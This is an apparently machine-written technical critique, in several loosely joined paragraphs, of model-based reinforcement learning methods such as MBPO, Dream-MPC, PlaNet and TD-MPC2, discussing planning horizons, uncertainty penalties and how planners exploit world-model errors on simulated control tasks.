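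The planner looked only five steps ahead, so a short horizon didn't prevent the failure. The policy had trained for 15,000 steps with the Hopper settings, which keep MBPO's rollouts to one step until step 20,000, so the planner relied on the model further ahead than the policy's training had. Pessimism didn't prevent the failure either. The second step shifts each state only a limited distance from the model's prediction, so it can't make up for a larger error. The shifts can even move the rollout further from the data. Herremans and colleagues mention both this danger and the planner's departures from the trained policy, but the test doesn't separate the two.

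Herremans and colleagues tested the effect of the cuts only on Reacher, and the method needs tuning for each task. They increased the size of the shifts until normal performance collapsed, lowered the disagreement threshold to compensate, and repeated this until they reached final thresholds of 0.05 for Reacher and 5.0 for Hopper. On Hopper, planning further ahead made the policy more robust, but the model's errors grew sharply beyond 70 steps. Planning 20 steps ahead took 0.09 seconds per decision on a fast graphics processor, about eleven times the length of one Hopper time step.

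*Dream-MPC* searches much less, taking five action sequences from the policy and improving each with a single gradient step. The version built on Dreamer, the predecessor of DreamerV3, evaluates the model 75 times per decision, compared with 120,000 for PlaNet, an older planner that scores 1,000 sequences in each of ten rounds. A smaller search should exploit fewer of the model's errors. If all the sequences were equally good and their errors independent, the highest score among five would be about 1.2 standard deviations too high, and the highest among 1,000 about 3.2.

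This version produced the small gap between predicted and actual returns on Acrobot Swingup without *Dream-MPC*'s uncertainty penalty, so the penalty can't explain the result. But the test covers only a few runs of one task, on which this version averaged 147 out of 1,000. The model evidently didn't greatly overestimate the returns of a weak policy, but the result doesn't show whether the same holds for harder tasks or stronger policies.

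In tests on the simulated dog, episodes with larger errors in the critic's estimates tended to have lower returns. The rank correlation was −0.74 when the policy acted alone, −0.66 with a planner that samples many action sequences, and −0.59 with *Dream-MPC*. The weaker correlations with planning are some evidence for the paper's suggestion that replanning compensates for some of the errors, but the differences are modest and come from one task.

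Penalising uncertainty during planning had mixed results. In one comparison, it made little difference to *Dream-MPC* on most tasks. When the researchers added the penalty to TD-MPC2's planner, the average score on eight humanoid tasks fell from 761 to 166, mostly because the score on a reaching task fell from 5,037 to 399.

Replanning also can't correct an error that recurs in every search. If the model predicts that one more push will open a locked door, the robot will keep pushing, because each new plan relies on the same prediction. The plan can't change until the model has been trained on the failed pushes.
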